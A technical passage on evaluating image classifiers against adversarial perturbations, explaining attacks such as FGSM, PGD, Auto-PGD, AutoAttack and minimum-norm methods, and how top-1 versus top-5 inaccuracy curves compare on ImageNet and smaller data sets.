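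The straight-line assumption becomes less accurate farther from the image, and FGSM tests only one point, at the full distance. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites a top-1 error of about 63–69% on ImageNet for perturbation sizes from 2/255 to 32/255. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) found in *DeepFool* that on some data sets FGSM left some images correctly classified even at very large ε. An inaccuracy curve from FGSM can therefore level off well below 100% because of the attack's limits, regardless of how vulnerable the classifier is. The attacks that replaced FGSM repeat its step many times, but FGSM is still useful as a quick check that the code works.

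### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Under an ℓ∞ limit, step k is

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

Here η is the step size and P is the projection, which moves the result to the nearest image that the limit allows. For ℓ∞, P adjusts each number separately. If a pixel began at 0.50 and ε is 0.03, a step that takes it to 0.54 ends at 0.53 after projection. A pixel that began at 0.99 stops at 1, the maximum value. For ℓ2, if the length of the whole perturbation exceeds ε, P multiplies the perturbation by ε/‖δ‖₂. The limit always applies to the distance from the original image, and the faulty code that Fort described broke this rule.

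An attack with very small steps may not get far enough, while one with large steps can jump back and forth across the best point. Dong and colleagues mostly used 20 steps of 0.15ε, enough to travel three times the permitted distance. They ran all 20 at each size in the binary search, so the seven-attack search above would need 140 forward and 140 backward passes per image.

PGD can also stop at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though another perturbation within the limit would cause an error. Testers reduce this risk by restarting the attack from random points within the limit and counting the image as an error if any run succeeds. Five runs of 100 steps require 500 forward and 500 backward passes for one image at one perturbation size.

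### The choice of loss

A network's raw scores, z, become probabilities through a formula called softmax, pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). Attacks on top-1 inaccuracy commonly use one of three losses:

- cross-entropy: −log p_y
- margin: max over i ≠ y of zᵢ, minus z_y
- difference of logits ratio (DLR): the margin divided by z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎, where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores

Suppose the true label scores 5 and the others 3, 1 and 0. The true label's probability is 0.86, the margin is −2 and the DLR is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change their ranking at any possible image, so the classifier is exactly as vulnerable as before. But in ordinary computer arithmetic, the true label's probability now rounds to 1 and the others to 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The margin changes to −200, while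 the DLR is still −0.5.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced the DLR loss, reports this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. At an ℓ∞ size of 0.031, the paper's attack measured an inaccuracy of 20.3% with cross-entropy, barely above the clean inaccuracy of 18.7%. With a targeted form of the DLR loss, it measured 58.8%.

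A targeted run picks one wrong label t and tries to raise its score above that of the true label y. Any misclassification counts as an error, even if the predicted label isn't t, because the target only guides the search. Without a target, the margin loss follows whichever wrong label currently has the highest score, although another label may be easier to reach. The targeted DLR loss replaces the margin with z_t − z_y and divides it by z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2.

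Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted attacks on 36 combinations of model and norm from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the targeted attack found more errors in 35 of them. For one network, inaccuracy was 51.6% under the untargeted attack and 64.1% under the targeted one. The comparison somewhat favoured the targeted attack, which had nine runs, one for each of the highest-scoring wrong labels, while the untargeted attack had five. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better.

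These losses all aim to take the true label out of first place; pushing it out of the top n calls for different ones.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, also by Croce and Hein, sets the step size automatically, so the tester chooses only the number of steps. The attack starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. It also uses momentum, moving three quarters of the way towards the new PGD point and adding a quarter of the previous move. At set checkpoints, it either halves the step size or keeps it the same. In a 100-step run, these checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

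At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the previous checkpoint and the step size was not halved there. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. The long first stage explores the permitted region, and the shorter later stages refine the best result.

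Croce and Hein tested Auto-PGD against six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models, giving each attack 100 steps and five restarts. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. It raised mean inaccuracy modestly over the PGD version that most often did best, from 45.2% to 46.0% with cross-entropy and from 49.5% to 51.5% with DLR. Changing Auto-PGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR added 5.5 percentage points, considerably more than the automatic step size added with either loss.

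### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as an error if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, one run of 100 steps
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, 100 steps for each of nine target labels
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that follows the boundary between labels, 100 steps for each of nine targets
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random, keeps the changes that help and uses only the scores, for up to 5,000 forward passes

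The ensemble uses the same settings for every model. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published models whose output involves no randomness. For 48 of them, they measured a higher inaccuracy than the model's original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. The table shows the inaccuracies of four CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ size of about 8/255, and identifies each network by the names of the researchers who trained it.

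| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 12.9% | 55.3% | 55.7% | 55.3% | 46.9% | 56.0% | 53.0% |
| Wang and Zhang | 7.2% | 40.9% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 35.8% | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Pang | 6.5% | 10.5% | 100% | 100% | 64.2% | 100% | 68.6% |
| Xiao | 20.7% | 60.0% | 67.7% | 20.7% | 79.6% | 81.5% | 47.6% |

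Three of the attacks give nearly the same results on Madry's network, so the choice among them matters little there. On Xiao's network, FAB found no errors beyond those the network already makes on unperturbed images, and Square Attack found the most. The output of Xiao's network jumps as the image changes, so its gradient is a poor guide for finding errors, but Square Attack does not use the gradient.

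The "All four" column is higher than the best single attack for Madry's, Wang and Zhang's and Xiao's networks because different attacks cause errors on different images. Averaging the attacks would seriously understate vulnerability. It would give Pang's network an inaccuracy of 69%, although an attacker could make it misclassify every image.

The compute AutoAttack needs depends on the model, because it stops attacking an image once one attack has succeeded. Scionis and colleagues found that, at 8/255, AutoAttack used a total of 192 forward and backward passes per image on a CIFAR-10 model with an inaccuracy of 100%, and 6,691 on one with an inaccuracy of 32.2%. The most robust models therefore take the most compute to test, and small perturbation sizes take more than large ones. Pan and colleagues put the time for the two models then at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking at about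 115 and 177 hours on one NVIDIA V100 graphics processor. Those times cover a single perturbation size, which gives one point on each model's curve.

Two later methods are designed to find more errors per pass. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built ensembles by repeatedly adding the attack, and the number of steps, that gave the most improvement per extra step. On 44 of 45 leading defences from RobustBench, their ensembles did at least as well as existing ones.

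Pan and colleagues' attack loosens the perturbation limit beyond ε for the first 10 of every 30 steps, which can carry the search past a dead end. After each step, the attack trims a copy of the image to within ε of the original and tests that copy, so every error it reports is valid. It found more errors than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 models, with about 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes.

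### DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack

DeepFool is an early minimum-norm attack that uses the same straight-line approximation as FGSM to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. For each wrong label k, let mₖ be the true label's score minus label k's score, and let wₖ be the gradient of label k's score minus the gradient of the true label's score. If the scores were straight-line functions, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary with label k would be mₖ/‖wₖ‖₂. DeepFool chooses the label with the smallest such distance, adds (mₖ/‖wₖ‖₂²)·wₖ to the input, and repeats from the new point until the predicted label changes. It then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. For ℓ∞, the distance is mₖ/‖wₖ‖₁, and each step changes every input value by that amount, in the direction given by the sign of the matching entry of wₖ.

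Each round needs a gradient for every label considered, so the computation time grows with the number of classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported 0.8 seconds per ImageNet photograph for one network, against 0.08 seconds for FGSM. They also found that DeepFool's perturbations were on average about a fifth the size of FGSM's or less. Part of that gap arises because they gave FGSM a single ε for all images, large enough to cause errors on 90% of them, whereas DeepFool's figure averages each image's own distance. In the ten-image example, even a perfect attack would need ε = 8/255 to reach 90%, while the average distance is 3.9/255.

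Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the size of the perturbation and the error into one quantity to minimise. In its untargeted ℓ2 form it is

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ, 0)

The second term is positive while the true label has the highest score and falls to zero once a wrong label's score matches it. After that, only the size of δ affects the objective. The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the image barely changes and the attack fails, while a large c produces errors with needlessly large perturbations. The attack therefore runs a binary search for the smallest c that works. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, it sets the pixel to (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searches over w.

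To compare losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 forward and backward passes per image. Cross-entropy, the usual choice at the time, was the worst loss, with an average perturbation about three times as large as that of the best. Later tests of the attack used far fewer steps. Pintor and colleagues, for example, used nine rounds of search over c with up to 250 steps each.

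### FMN and APGD-min

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), by Pintor and colleagues, avoids the search over c by changing the limit during a single run. Let m be the true label's score minus the highest other score, so that m is negative when the classifier is wrong, and let g be the gradient of m. Each step first updates the limit ε:

- If the attack has not yet found an error, ε becomes ‖δ‖ + m/‖g‖*, the straight-line estimate of the distance to the boundary. The norm ‖g‖* is ℓ1 when the perturbation's norm is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 when that norm is ℓ2.
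- If the current image is an error, ε shrinks by a small fraction, and never exceeds the smallest successful perturbation so far.
- If the current image is correct but the attack has found an error before, ε grows by a small fraction.

The attack then moves the image a short way against g to lower m, and projects the result onto the new limit. If m is 0.6 and ‖g‖₁ is 20, the first ℓ∞ limit is 0.03, or about 7.7/255. The image crosses the boundary back and forth as the fractions and steps shrink, and the attack keeps the smallest perturbation that caused an error. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the attack's settings, describes a version that starts with no limit so that the attack can explore freely in its first steps.

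FMN rarely needed more than 100 steps to come within 10% of its 1,000-pass result. It finds the whole curve at once, yet it was no weaker than PGD at a fixed size in the one direct comparison. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs at an ℓ∞ size of 0.0004, Pintor and colleagues reported success rates of 55.2% for FMN and 51.0% for PGD on one ordinary network, and 49.0% for both on another.

That size is about a tenth of one brightness step. Rounding the pixels to whole steps, as an ordinary image file requires, would erase such a perturbation. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded their attacked images, which made the attacks slightly weaker. A tester interested in files that an attacker could save should round before checking for an error and measuring the distance. The smallest possible ℓ∞ change is then 1/255.

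APGD-min, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in July 2026, gives Auto-PGD an adjustable limit like FMN's. It starts from the straight-line distance estimate, then shrinks the limit after a success and expands it after a failure. The step size scales with the limit. At its checkpoints, it halves the step and returns to the smallest successful perturbation. One run can therefore replace a series of Auto-PGD runs at different sizes.

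### Choosing attacks now

Scionis and colleagues assembled seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and APGD-min but not DeepFool or the Carlini–Wagner attack. They used 17 models to choose how to divide a budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image among the attacks, then tested the resulting ensembles on 13 other models.

The best way to divide the passes depended on the norm. For ℓ∞, the largest budget went to FMN, APGD-min with two losses, and another gradient method. Restarts took 8,700 of the 12,000 passes, and targeted runs took only 100. For ℓ2, targeted runs took 4,700. AutoAttack, by contrast, uses most of its gradient steps for targeted runs under both norms.

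At AutoAttack's usual ℓ2 sizes, the 12,000-pass minimum-norm ensemble found at least as many errors as AutoAttack on all 13 test models, and its measured inaccuracy was 1.5 points higher on average. For ℓ∞, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five models, and AutoAttack's measured inaccuracy was 0.2 points higher on average. A tester who needs one ℓ∞ value to compare with published results therefore has little reason to switch from AutoAttack. The ensemble is more practical for a whole curve, since Scionis and colleagues had to run AutoAttack at ten sizes per model to approximate one.

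The tester can also start with the 4,000-pass ensemble and extend the same run later. Extra passes can only reduce the distances, and so can only raise the inaccuracy curve. If a new model has a higher curve after 4,000 passes than an established model has after 12,000, further attacks on the new model cannot reverse that result.

All seven attacks use gradients, so they could miss most of the errors on a network like Xiao's. Also running Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, at a few perturbation sizes would help find them. Its results go in the same list of distances. If it makes the network misclassify an image at 4/255 and the other attacks found no error below 7/255, the tester records the norm of Square Attack's perturbation as that image's distance and sorts the list again.

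## What changes when the true label must leave the top n

The same classifier looks less vulnerable as n grows, because more wrong labels have to outscore the true one. A tester therefore needs a reason for choosing n.

### Why more than one label can be right

The habit of accepting five labels comes from the ImageNet challenge, an image-recognition contest that began in 2010. Labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much, so the organisers gave each picture one label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) illustrates the resulting problem with a picture labelled "strawberry" that also shows an apple. An algorithm can't know which of the two to name. The organisers therefore let each algorithm return up to five labels per image and counted an error only if none of them matched. If dᵢⱼ is 0 when the j-th label for image i matches and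 1 when it doesn't, the error over N images is

(1/N) · Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

When the five labels are the classifier's five highest-ranked, this is its clean top-5 inaccuracy. The organisers also computed the top-1 error and a hierarchical error, which penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5. The images were unperturbed, so the rankings may not agree under attack.

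Pictures like the strawberry and apple are common. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked people to identify the objects in 10,000 of the validation images, and 2,156 showed objects from more than one class. Every network they tested was roughly ten percentage points less accurate on those images. In 650 of them, most annotators thought the label did not name the main object. In an extreme case from *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), a photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a desk, a keyboard and a printer.

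Estimates of how many ImageNet validation images need several labels run from 11% to 33%. The highest comes from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), where annotators at first labelled every object they could find, even ones a few dozen pixels across. The share also varies between image sets. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) puts it at about 16% for the ImageNet validation set and 48% for ImageNetV2, a later set collected in much the same way. According to *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), the labels missing from such images explain up to 60% of models' top-1 errors.

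Some classes are also nearly identical. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and "laptop" and "notebook". Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a network that matches images to written names, on the training photographs labelled "laptop". It classified 35.8% of them as "laptop" and 44.6% as "notebook". When two such labels have almost the same score, a tiny perturbation can swap them, and the image's top-1 minimum distance is close to zero. The swap is harmless and doesn't count towards top-5 inaccuracy.

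The last reason is that some services, such as the cloud vision services that Tursynbek and colleagues list, return several labels. For these services, n should equal the number of labels that the product displays or passes on. If a photo library files each picture under three labels, an attacker who wants to hide a picture from a search for its true label must push that label out of the top three, so n should be 3.

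### Where only the first label counts

A system that acts only on the top label fails whenever that label is wrong, regardless of where the true label ranks. Sen, Sen and Chatterjee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*, used FGSM on four photographs of fish that the ResNet-101 network had classified correctly. After the attack, the network classified an electric ray as a loggerhead turtle with 74% probability and a hammerhead as a tiger shark with 72%. In both cases the true label still ranked third. The true labels of the other two photographs, a goldfish and a tiger shark, dropped out of the top five. The attack therefore caused four top-1 errors but only two top-5 errors.

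Tsipras and colleagues raise a related objection, that top-5 accuracy doesn't penalize most confusions between objects in the same picture, but also doesn't penalize some real mistakes on pictures with one object. They prefer to count an answer as correct if it names any object in the picture. By that measure, the networks did about equally well on pictures with one object and with several.

The same idea applies to attacks: if Y is the set of acceptable labels for an image, the attacker succeeds when some label outside Y outscores every label in Y. One wrong label is again enough, but swapping "laptop" for "notebook" no longer counts as a success. For a system that acts on a single label, this criterion is more suitable than top-5, but someone must first list the acceptable labels. Volkov and colleagues have published such lists for the whole validation set, along with the pairs of equivalent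 classes.

Their annotations also show that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that 3.8% of the images contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A larger n can't fix this, because a classifier still counts as correct on such an image only while an incorrect label stays in its top n.

### Why a larger n can only lower the curve

If the tester breaks ties the same way for every n, the set Tₙ(x) of the n highest-ranked labels is always contained in Tₙ₊₁(x). Every perturbation that causes a top-(n+1) error therefore also causes a top-n error, and at any ε

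Iₙ₊₁(ε) ≤ Iₙ(ε)

The same reasoning applies to each image's minimum distance for a given n, written dₙ. Raising n removes perturbations from the set that qualifies and never adds any, so the smallest one can't shrink:

dₙ₊₁ ≥ dₙ

When n equals the number of classes, no label can leave the top n, and the inaccuracy is zero at every perturbation size.

Take the ten images from the top-1 example and add a top-5 minimum distance for each, again in units of 1/255:

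| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 distance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Top-5 distance | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 14 | 20 |

Counting the distances up to each ε gives two curves:

| ε (in units of 1/255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 inaccuracy | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
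| Top-5 inaccuracy | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

The classifier gets image 1 wrong before any attack, but the true label is among its top five predictions, so the top-5 curve starts at zero. At 4/255 the curves are 30 points apart because the attacker can push the true labels of images 4, 6 and 7 out of first place but not out of the top five. Half of the images count as top-1 errors at 2/255 and half count as top-5 errors at 5/255.

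Measured distances can break these rules because attacks do not always find the smallest perturbation. Suppose a top-1 attack on image 8 finds nothing smaller than 11/255, while a top-5 attack finds a perturbation of size 10/255. The second perturbation also causes a top-1 error, so the tester should lower the top-1 distance to 10/255. Saving the true label's rank after every attack is useful, since one perturbation can improve the estimate for several values of n.

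### The distance to several rivals

How much larger a top-n perturbation must be than a top-1 perturbation depends on the directions of the rival labels. We can work this out exactly for a linear classifier, which scores each label with a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Let gᵢ be the true label's lead over rival i, and let vᵢ be the rival's weights minus the true label's. A perturbation δ changes the lead to gᵢ − vᵢ·δ, where vᵢ·δ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The rival ties with the true label when vᵢ·δ = gᵢ.

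The largest value that vᵢ·δ can reach with a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ is ‖vᵢ‖*·‖δ‖. Here ‖·‖* is the dual norm, which is ℓ1 for ℓ∞ perturbations, ℓ2 for ℓ2 perturbations and ℓ∞ for ℓ1 perturbations. The distance to rival i, which DeepFool estimates at each step, is therefore

rᵢ = gᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖*

Suppose a two-pixel image has a lead of 0.6 over a rival label and a weight difference of (3, −4). The dual norms of the weight difference are 7 for ℓ∞ perturbations, 5 for ℓ2 and 4 for ℓ1. Dividing the lead by each norm gives the smallest perturbation that ties the two labels' scores, which is about 0.086 in ℓ∞, 0.12 in ℓ2 and 0.15 in ℓ1.

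The top-1 minimum distance is the smallest rᵢ. For a top-n error, n rivals must be ahead at the same point, so one perturbation has to satisfy vᵢ·δ ≥ gᵢ for all of them. Any group of n rivals contains at least one that is no closer than the n-th nearest, and the perturbation has to be large enough to reach it. If r₍ₙ₎ is the n-th smallest single-rival distance, then

dₙ ≥ r₍ₙ₎

The distance dₙ equals the distance to the n-th nearest rival if the shortest step to that rival also takes the image past the nearer ones. Otherwise dₙ can be much larger.

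Suppose that the true label has just two rivals, at ℓ2 distances 3 and 4. The top-1 distance is 3. If the rivals lie in perpendicular directions, the attacker has to move 3 in one direction and 4 in the other, so the top-2 distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. More generally, let θ be the angle between the two directions. If cos θ is at least 3/4, a step of 4 towards the farther rival passes both. At wider angles, the top-2 distance is √(25 − 24 cos θ) / sin θ:

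| Angle between the directions | Up to 41° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 distance | 4 | 4.2 | 5 | 7.0 | 13.5 | none |

At 180°, moving towards one rival means moving away from the other. For example, a classifier might sort inputs by a single number x, with a score of x for "bright", −x for "dark" and always 3.5 for "medium". At x = 0.5, "medium" comes first. "Bright" overtakes it if x rises by more than 3, and "dark" overtakes it if x falls by more than 4. No value of x is both above 3.5 and below −3.5, so "medium" never falls to third place. If some validation examples have the true label "medium", the top-2 inaccuracy curve levels off below 100%, however large ε becomes.

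Tursynbek and colleagues argue that the boundaries with n rivals always share a point, because an image contains far more than n numbers. This holds if the weight differences are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. But if two rivals' weight differences point in exactly opposite directions, their boundaries are parallel and never meet. Such rivals are probably rare for photographs with 150,000 numbers, but nearly opposite weight differences can still make the top-n distance very large. The limits on pixel brightness may also rule out the point where the boundaries meet.

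The attacker can also choose which rival classes to promote. With 1,000 classes, there are about 8.2 trillion possible groups of five rivals, and the top-5 distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that raises all five classes in any one group above the true label. That is too many groups to check individually, even for a linear classifier.

In a neural network the boundaries curve, so the formulas are only local estimates. On ImageNet, Tursynbek and colleagues found that their top-5 attack needed perturbations with an average ℓ∞ size 2.75 times that of DeepFool's top-1 perturbations. The ratio was 2.7 for top-3 on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 for top-3 on MNIST. Both attacks overestimate the minimum distances. In a separate ℓ2 test on ImageNet, a slower attack found top-5 perturbations about half as large as those from the Tursynbek attack, so the true ratio may be lower.

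### Top-1 and top-5 curves for one network

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, provide an early model for measuring both curves. They attacked Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with all 50,000 validation images at ℓ∞ sizes from 2/255 to 128/255, and recorded its top-1 and top-5 accuracy under three attacks:

- the fast method, which is FGSM
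- the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in steps of 1/255 and keeps the result within the limit
- the least-likely class method, which takes steps of the same size towards the label that the network ranked last for the clean image

Both iterative attacks ran for ε + 4 or 1.25ε rounds, whichever was smaller, with ε measured in brightness steps. This gives 10 rounds at 8/255 and 132 at 128/255. Kurakin and colleagues included the third attack because ImageNet has so many similar classes that the other two may only change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another.

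Even at the smallest perturbation size, the fast method halved top-1 accuracy and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Accuracy then stayed roughly level until 32/255 and fell slowly to almost zero at 128/255. The largest perturbations made the pictures unrecognisable to people too, so the results at those sizes are of little use for judging the network. The basic iterative method caused more errors than the fast method below 48/255, but it did not become more effective at larger sizes. The least-likely class method made the network misclassify most images even at small sizes.

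They plotted these curves but gave exact figures for smaller samples, with a separate sample of 102 random images for each combination of attack and perturbation size. The table converts their accuracies into inaccuracies.

| ε | Fast, top-1 | Fast, top-5 | Basic iterative, top-1 | Basic iterative, top-5 | Least-likely, top-1 | Least-likely, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 64.7% | 46.1% | 71.6% | 58.8% | 79.4% | 55.9% |
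| 4/255 | 66.7% | 49.0% | 87.3% | 75.5% | 90.2% | 75.5% |
| 8/255 | 69.6% | 42.2% | 73.5% | 68.6% | 100% | 93.1% |
| 16/255 | 63.7% | 41.2% | 71.6% | 68.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Clean inaccuracy averaged 22.5% for top-1 and 5.7% for top-5 across the twelve samples. The margin of error on a single entry can reach ten percentage points, and each sample contains different images, so small differences are not meaningful.

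Under the fast method, top-5 inaccuracy stays 18 to 27 percentage points below top-1 inaccuracy at every perturbation size. Under the least-likely class method, the difference shrinks from 23.5 points at 2/255 to nothing at 16/255. This pattern is too large to be chance. A perturbation of 16/255 can therefore push true labels out of the top five, even though the fast method leaves many of them there. The least-likely class method targets only one wrong label, but that label is usually very unlike the true one, and labels similar to the target probably rise as well.

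Kurakin and colleagues also printed the attacked images, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. With the fast method at 16/255, 63.6% of the photographs still produced top-1 errors and 32.3% produced top-5 errors. Photographing the images undid 12.5% of the attack's top-1 errors and 40.0% of its top-5 errors. Top-5 errors are usually easier to undo because the true label only has to return to the top five, not to first place.

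### How much of the gap comes from the attack

Sen and colleagues measured top-1 and top-5 error under FGSM for the ImageNet networks ResNet-101, AlexNet and RegNetY 400MF. The error rates also include images that the network got wrong without an attack, so they are inaccuracies as defined here.

| ε | ResNet-101, top-1 | ResNet-101, top-5 | AlexNet, top-1 | AlexNet, top-5 | RegNetY, top-1 | RegNetY, top-5 |
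|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.30% | 2.16% | 28.06% | 9.90% | 18.72% | 3.76% |
| 0.01 | 77.18% | 33.34% | 79.04% | 44.16% | 89.56% | 53.12% |
| 0.02 | 87.10% | 48.78% | 92.28% | 65.30% | 95.12% | 66.16% |
| 0.03 | 90.50% | 55.62% | 96.36% | 75.92% | 96.42% | 71.44% |
| 0.04 | 91.58% | 58.98% | 98.02% | 81.78% | 96.80% | 73.98% |
| 0.05 | 92.02% | 60.82% | 98.80% | 85.84% | 97.00% | 75.30% |
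| 0.06 | 92.20% | 61.60% | 99.10% | 88.34% | 97.08% | 75.68% |
| 0.07 | 92.02% | 61.96% | 99.24% | 89.98% | 96.74% | 75.88% |
| 0.08 | 91.88% | 62.16% | 99.34% | 91.02% | 96.68% | 76.04% |
| 0.09 | 91.66% | 61.84% | 99.38% | 92.18% | 96.50% | 75.86% |
| 0.10 | 91.06% | 61.80% | 99.48% | 92.84% | 96.24% | 75.72% |

Sen and colleagues describe an ε of 0.02 as a change of about one brightness step out of 255, but on a 0–1 pixel scale it would be about five steps. Their description fits if they applied the limit to normalised pixel values, and the whole table would then cover changes of up to about six steps. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests a sample of 5,000 images. These images may have been easier than usual, since AlexNet's top-5 error on unperturbed images is 9.90% here, while the team that built it won the 2012 challenge with 16.4%.

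The choice of n affects the comparison between networks. At ε = 0.03, AlexNet and RegNetY have nearly the same top-1 inaccuracy, but AlexNet's top-5 inaccuracy is 4.5 points higher.

At the larger perturbation sizes, the errors of ResNet-101 and RegNetY fall slightly after a peak, so FGSM is failing to find some errors. A better attack might have lifted ResNet-101's top-5 curve above the 62% at which it levels off. FGSM can be even more misleading for networks trained on single-step attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) that such networks could do better on attacked images than on clean ones. This can happen because the attack uses the true label to construct the perturbation, and the network can learn to recognise the resulting pattern.

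A direct comparison of attacks suggests that much of the gap between top-1 and top-5 can disappear. Lin, Ahmadi and Jiang (2019), in *Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked VGG16, an ordinary ImageNet network, on 5,000 random validation images at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. They ran each attack once to cause top-1 errors and again to cause top-5 errors. These are the resulting inaccuracies of the undefended network:

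| Attack | Top-1 inaccuracy | Top-5 inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 8.6% |
| FGSM | 97.8% | 84.6% |
| PGD | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| DeepFool | 98.8% | 94.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.9% | 70.0% |

Under FGSM, about 15% of the images keep their true label in the top five. Under PGD, 1% do, so at the customary 8/255 this network is almost as vulnerable for n = 5 as for n = 1. Testers need smaller perturbations to see the effect of n on such a network.

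An attack's top-1 result is also a poor guide to its top-5 result. The Carlini–Wagner attack matched PGD for top-1 but came last for top-5. This may be partly because the attack minimises the perturbation's ℓ2 size, while Lin and colleagues limited the ℓ∞ size.

A top-5 run also cannot supply the top-1 curve. When Lin and colleagues used FGSM to seek top-5 errors, the network's top-1 inaccuracy was 86.9%, compared with 97.8% when they sought top-1 errors. They kept the original image whenever the attack failed to cause a top-5 error, so they left some images unperturbed even though the attack could have caused a top-1 error on them.

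### Reading n against the number of classes

If a classifier ranked C labels at random, the true label would fall outside the top n with probability 1 − n/C. For n = 5, that is 99.5% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 50% on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, which have ten. A top-5 inaccuracy of 50% is therefore no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, but far better than guessing on ImageNet.

Tursynbek and colleagues report results for two ten-class data sets. They set FGSM's perturbation size so that the attack changed the network's top prediction on about 90% of the images, then counted how often the original prediction also dropped out of the top n. The last row shows the results expected from random ranking.

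| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.1% | 43.0% | 22.1% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 78.5% | 66.2% | 53.5% | 43.7% |
| Random ranking | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |

The attack left the original answer ranked only slightly better than chance on CIFAR-10, but usually second or third on MNIST. The two networks look equally vulnerable at n = 1, but by n = 5 their inaccuracy rates differ by a factor of seven.

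The number of classes also changes the attacker's task. A top-5 error requires five other classes to score above the true label, and the attacker has 999 to choose from on ImageNet but only nine on CIFAR-10. With only nine, the attacker is more likely to need some that lie in conflicting directions. When n = 9 and there are ten classes, the true label must come last.

Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are also closely related. The challenge includes 120 breeds of dog, and Tsipras and colleagues count 24 breeds of terrier among the classes. An attacker can push one terrier out of the top five by getting the classifier to rank five other terriers above it, and a person might consider that a trivial mistake. If a class has no close relatives, the five classes ranked above it must be quite different from it, so the same n can require a much more serious error. Grouping the results by type of class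 would show how many top-5 errors are of each kind.

Most of the reasons for using a larger n do not apply to small data sets. Kurakin and colleagues describe the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 as few and highly distinct, so a tester has little need to allow for near-synonyms. Top-1 is the natural measure for such data, and top-2 or top-3 can supplement it if a product displays that many labels. No choice of n on CIFAR-10 is as selective as top-5 on ImageNet, because even one label is 10% of the CIFAR-10 classes.

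## Attacks designed to push the true label out of the top n

An easy way to estimate a top-5 curve is to run an ordinary top-1 attack and count the perturbed images whose true label is no longer in the top five. This gives a lower bound on top-5 inaccuracy, but the bound can be far below the actual value because a top-1 attack may stop as soon as one wrong label ranks above the true one.

### Where a top-1 attack leaves the true label

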